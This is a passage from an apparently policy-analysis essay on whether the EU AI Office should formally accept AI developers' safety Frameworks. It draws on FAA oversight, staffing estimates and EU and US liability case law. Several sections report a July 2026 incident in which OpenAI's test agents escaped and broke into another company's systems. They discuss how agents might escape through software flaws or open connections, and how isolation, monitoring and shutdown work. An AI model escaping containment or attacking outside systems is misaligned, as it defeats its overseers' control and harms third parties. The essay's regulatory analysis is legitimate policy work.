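Yearly averages also understate the staff needed to avoid queues at busy times. If four developers wanted to launch models in the same fortnight, the Office would need 16 officials at once for the documents alone. Developers can't spread their launches to suit the Office, and a rival's release gives them a reason to hurry.

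For a developer's first Framework, the delay would depend on the Code's timetable. In the earlier example, the Office received the Framework on 8 February and the developer launched its model on 1 March. A four-week review would delay that launch by about a week, even if the officials had no questions. If they sent the Framework back once, the delay might be a month. The developer's later models wouldn't have to wait, as long as the acceptance stayed valid while the Office considered its renewal.

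The FAA would have had a much larger task. If its inspectors had needed five days to accept each of the 2,550 systems, the work would have kept 64 of them busy for a year, compared with six officials for the Frameworks. The number of firms is therefore a good reason for the FAA to take declarations, but a weak reason for the AI Office to neither accept nor reject the Frameworks.

Most of the cost to firms doesn't depend on acceptance. The FAA estimated that its rule would cost the firms it covers $47.4 million a year for developing and running their systems, excluding the cost of fixing any hazards they found. They have to pay this whether or not an inspector reviews their systems first. A signatory also has to write its Framework regardless, so a formal decision would mainly add waiting and staff time spent answering questions.

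A duty to decide would also make the Office look at every developer. AI Founders expects a unit of 36 to enforce the rules selectively, mostly in response to complaints. In the Dagens PS article, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns against focusing supervision on cyberattacks and loss of control because they make headlines, at the expense of other risks. With a yearly decision, someone would have to read what each developer was doing about manipulation, even if the developer had stayed out of the news. But officials couldn't follow up a break-in while doing that reading, and Canada's experience with its inspectors suggests that the follow-up would suffer.

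The Office might also get information more easily. According to The Next Web, the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Office can now demand access, but a developer loses little by being slow to provide it. If a developer needed the Office's approval to launch, it would want to give officials everything they needed quickly.

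### Whether a decision would have reached the July tests

If the models were still unreleased during the July 2026 tests, a check at release would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into another company's systems. Acceptance of OpenAI's Framework could have come much earlier, because the Framework applies throughout a model's development and the company needed a framework before it launched its previous models.

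But the officials would have had to ask the right questions. The Code calls only for high-level descriptions, so a reviewer could easily have accepted a one-sentence promise of secure test environments. An official would have learned more by asking how OpenAI isolated its agents, who watched them and who could stop them. Similarly, the turboprop airline's inspectors can ask who counts the bags at night only if it occurs to them that the night shift might be different.

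Even a careful review would not prevent every escape. If an agent uses an undiscovered software flaw, the developer can't describe the flaw and the Office can't object to it. The Office could still ask what would happen after an escape, for example whether anyone would notice within an hour and be able to shut everything down. If somebody has mistakenly left open a connection that an agent could escape through, an inspector at the firm might find it, but someone reading the Framework in Brussels would not. Acceptance would therefore have done the most good here if it had included a visit, as certification of a European airline does.

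The Office would also need legal authority over tests, and lawyers disagree about whether it has that authority. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* says that the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

The exception for real-world testing gives the Office only limited help, because the Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to leave the laboratory. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. Including development would have little effect if everything before release were exempt.

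The exemption may not apply to all the models involved. The Next Web names one as Sol, OpenAI's flagship, and mentions that developers were ranking it on a coding leaderboard in the same month. If OpenAI had already released Sol, it could hardly claim to be testing it before release. A check at release would then have come before the attack, but it would mostly have covered what customers could do with Sol rather than OpenAI's own tests of it.

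Acceptance might have made more difference after the attack. An authority that can suspend an acceptance can tell the developer to stop the activity until the developer shows that the problem is solved, much as an aviation authority must limit or prohibit an activity after a level 1 finding. The AI Office sent questions instead, and according to Hardwareluxx, the Commission had not established any breach by October. But an authority must know what happened before it can use a power of suspension. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

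### Whether acceptance would protect the developer

A developer with an accepted Framework would probably be safer from fines, but only for what the Office had accepted. EU courts protect legitimate expectations, so an authority can't freely go back on an assurance that someone has relied on. The assurance must be precise, unconditional and consistent, and come from an authorised source. A formal acceptance could meet that test for the risk tiers in a Framework, but it wouldn't cover a developer that ignored those tiers or gave the Office false information about them.

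Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A developer could argue that using a method the Office had examined and accepted wasn't negligent. Signatories to a code of practice already get a smaller benefit without formal acceptance, because the same article requires the Commission to consider their commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

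Reassurance from an official body doesn't always protect a company from fines. In *Schenker* (2013), freight forwarders had fixed prices in Austria, relying on a law firm's advice and an Austrian court's ruling that their cartel was too minor to be prohibited. The EU's Court of Justice held that neither excused them from fines under EU competition law. However, the Austrian court had applied only national law. A developer could make a stronger case if the Commission tried to fine it after accepting its Framework, because the same body would have made both decisions.

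The AI Act already provides for one decision of this kind. Christoph explains that when the Commission makes a developer's commitments binding, it can also declare that it has no further grounds for action. In competition cases, the Commission can reopen such a decision if the facts change, the firm breaks its commitments or the firm's information turns out to be misleading. The AI Act doesn't state these conditions. A law on accepting Frameworks would need to state them, because a model's abilities can change considerably in a year.

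Formal acceptance of a Framework would give its developer little protection against lawsuits by people it had harmed. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a case about a fatal light-aircraft crash, a US appeals court held that FAA approval of a design doesn't by itself bar a lawsuit over a defect in it. Under the EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software, a manufacturer isn't liable if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. A developer could rarely use this defence, because it would have written the accepted Framework itself.

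An authority that accepts a firm's SMS can still penalise the firm. The FAA accepted Boeing's system in 2020 but proposed fines of about $3.1 million in September 2025 for violations, some of them connected with the door-panel accident. Acceptance may protect a firm more in practice than in law. FAA officials deferred to Southwest's own assessment of its baggage errors, although no law required them to.

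The same could happen at the AI Office. If officials accepted a Framework and later found its limits far too lax, acting against the developer would mean admitting their own mistake. The Office could give enforcement to different people, but with 36 officials it would be hard to keep them separate from those who accepted the Framework.

### Whether the authority would share the blame

American law protects the FAA from most claims that it certified something carelessly. In 1973 a fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 near Paris killed most of the people on board. The airline and relatives of some victims sued the US government, arguing that its inspectors should not have approved the aircraft. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected the claims. It held that the manufacturer is responsible for meeting the safety rules, and that the agency may decide as a matter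 of policy how much of the manufacturer's work to check.

That protection has a limit. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court allowed a claim that officials had skipped steps the rules required before granting a licence. An authority that promises to check 20 specific things therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises only to consider a document. This could tempt the people writing an acceptance procedure to keep it vague, which would make acceptance less informative.

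Canada's government had to pay damages over a 1984 crash that killed six passengers on an aircraft operated by Wapiti Aviation, a small Alberta airline. Officials at Transport Canada had known for some time that the airline was breaking safety rules and had done little about it. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence against the government in *Swanson v. Canada* (1991). The officials were at fault for failing to act on what they knew about an airline that already had its certificate, not for certifying it. An authority that merely receives documents could face a similar complaint if it read about a danger in one of them and did nothing.

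People harmed by a model would struggle to win damages from the EU, whether or not the Commission had formally accepted the model's Framework. They would have to show that the Commission had committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals, and that this directly caused their loss. Where officials have wide discretion, as they would in judging a Framework, the courts ask whether they manifestly and gravely exceeded it. Acceptance would give victims a decision to challenge, but probably not a much better chance of compensation.

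Developers would gain more from a decision they could challenge. They could ask the EU courts to annul a refusal, so the Office would have to hear the developer first, give reasons and keep a file that supported those reasons. The estimate above includes time for this work. These requirements would also discourage officials from rejecting a Framework on a hunch.

### What the Office's silence means

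EU law treats an authority's silence as consent only where legislation provides for it. For example, if the Commission misses its deadline for deciding on a notified merger, the merger counts as approved. The AI Act contains no such clause for Frameworks.

A developer might still point to a 1987 case in which the Commission took 26 months to decide that a Dutch shipbuilder, Rijn-Schelde-Verolme, had received unlawful state aid. The Court of Justice held that the delay had given the company reason to believe it could keep the money. But the Commission had a duty to decide in that case, and later judgments have applied the ruling narrowly. The AI Office has no duty to respond to a developer's Framework, so its silence isn't a delay. At most, a developer could say that it gave the Office its Framework a year ago, heard no objection and so wasn't negligent.

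In the EU, notifying a regulator has also given firms legal protection. From 1962, firms could notify the Commission of agreements that might restrict competition. The Commission could not then fine them for the conduct they had described until it reached a decision, unless it lifted this protection after a preliminary review. Firms therefore notified almost everything, and the Commission built up a backlog of tens of thousands of notifications. It closed most cases with an informal "comfort letter" saying that it saw no reason to act on the facts it had. In 2004 the EU abolished the system and told firms to assess their own agreements, partly so that officials could concentrate on serious infringements.

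With about ten Frameworks, the AI Office wouldn't have that backlog. It could send each developer something like a comfort letter, stating which version it had read, what it had looked at and that it had no objection for now. The letter would take less work than a full decision, and the Office could keep the right to change its mind. Developers might not value it much for that reason, and firms had the same complaint about the old comfort letters, which didn't bind national courts.

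Without a reply, a developer can't tell whether the Office is satisfied, has doubts or hasn't read the framework. A careful developer might delay useful changes to avoid drawing attention to them, and a less careful one could take the silence as permission. Members of the public who hear that a developer has "submitted its safety framework to the EU" may well assume that EU officials have checked it.

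Acceptance could also mislead the public, perhaps more than receipt does, because passengers could hardly have known how little the FAA's acceptance of Boeing's SMS meant for work in Boeing's factories. Under either system, the Office could reduce the misunderstanding by publishing what it had examined and when. Under the present system, it would sometimes have to report that it had examined nothing.
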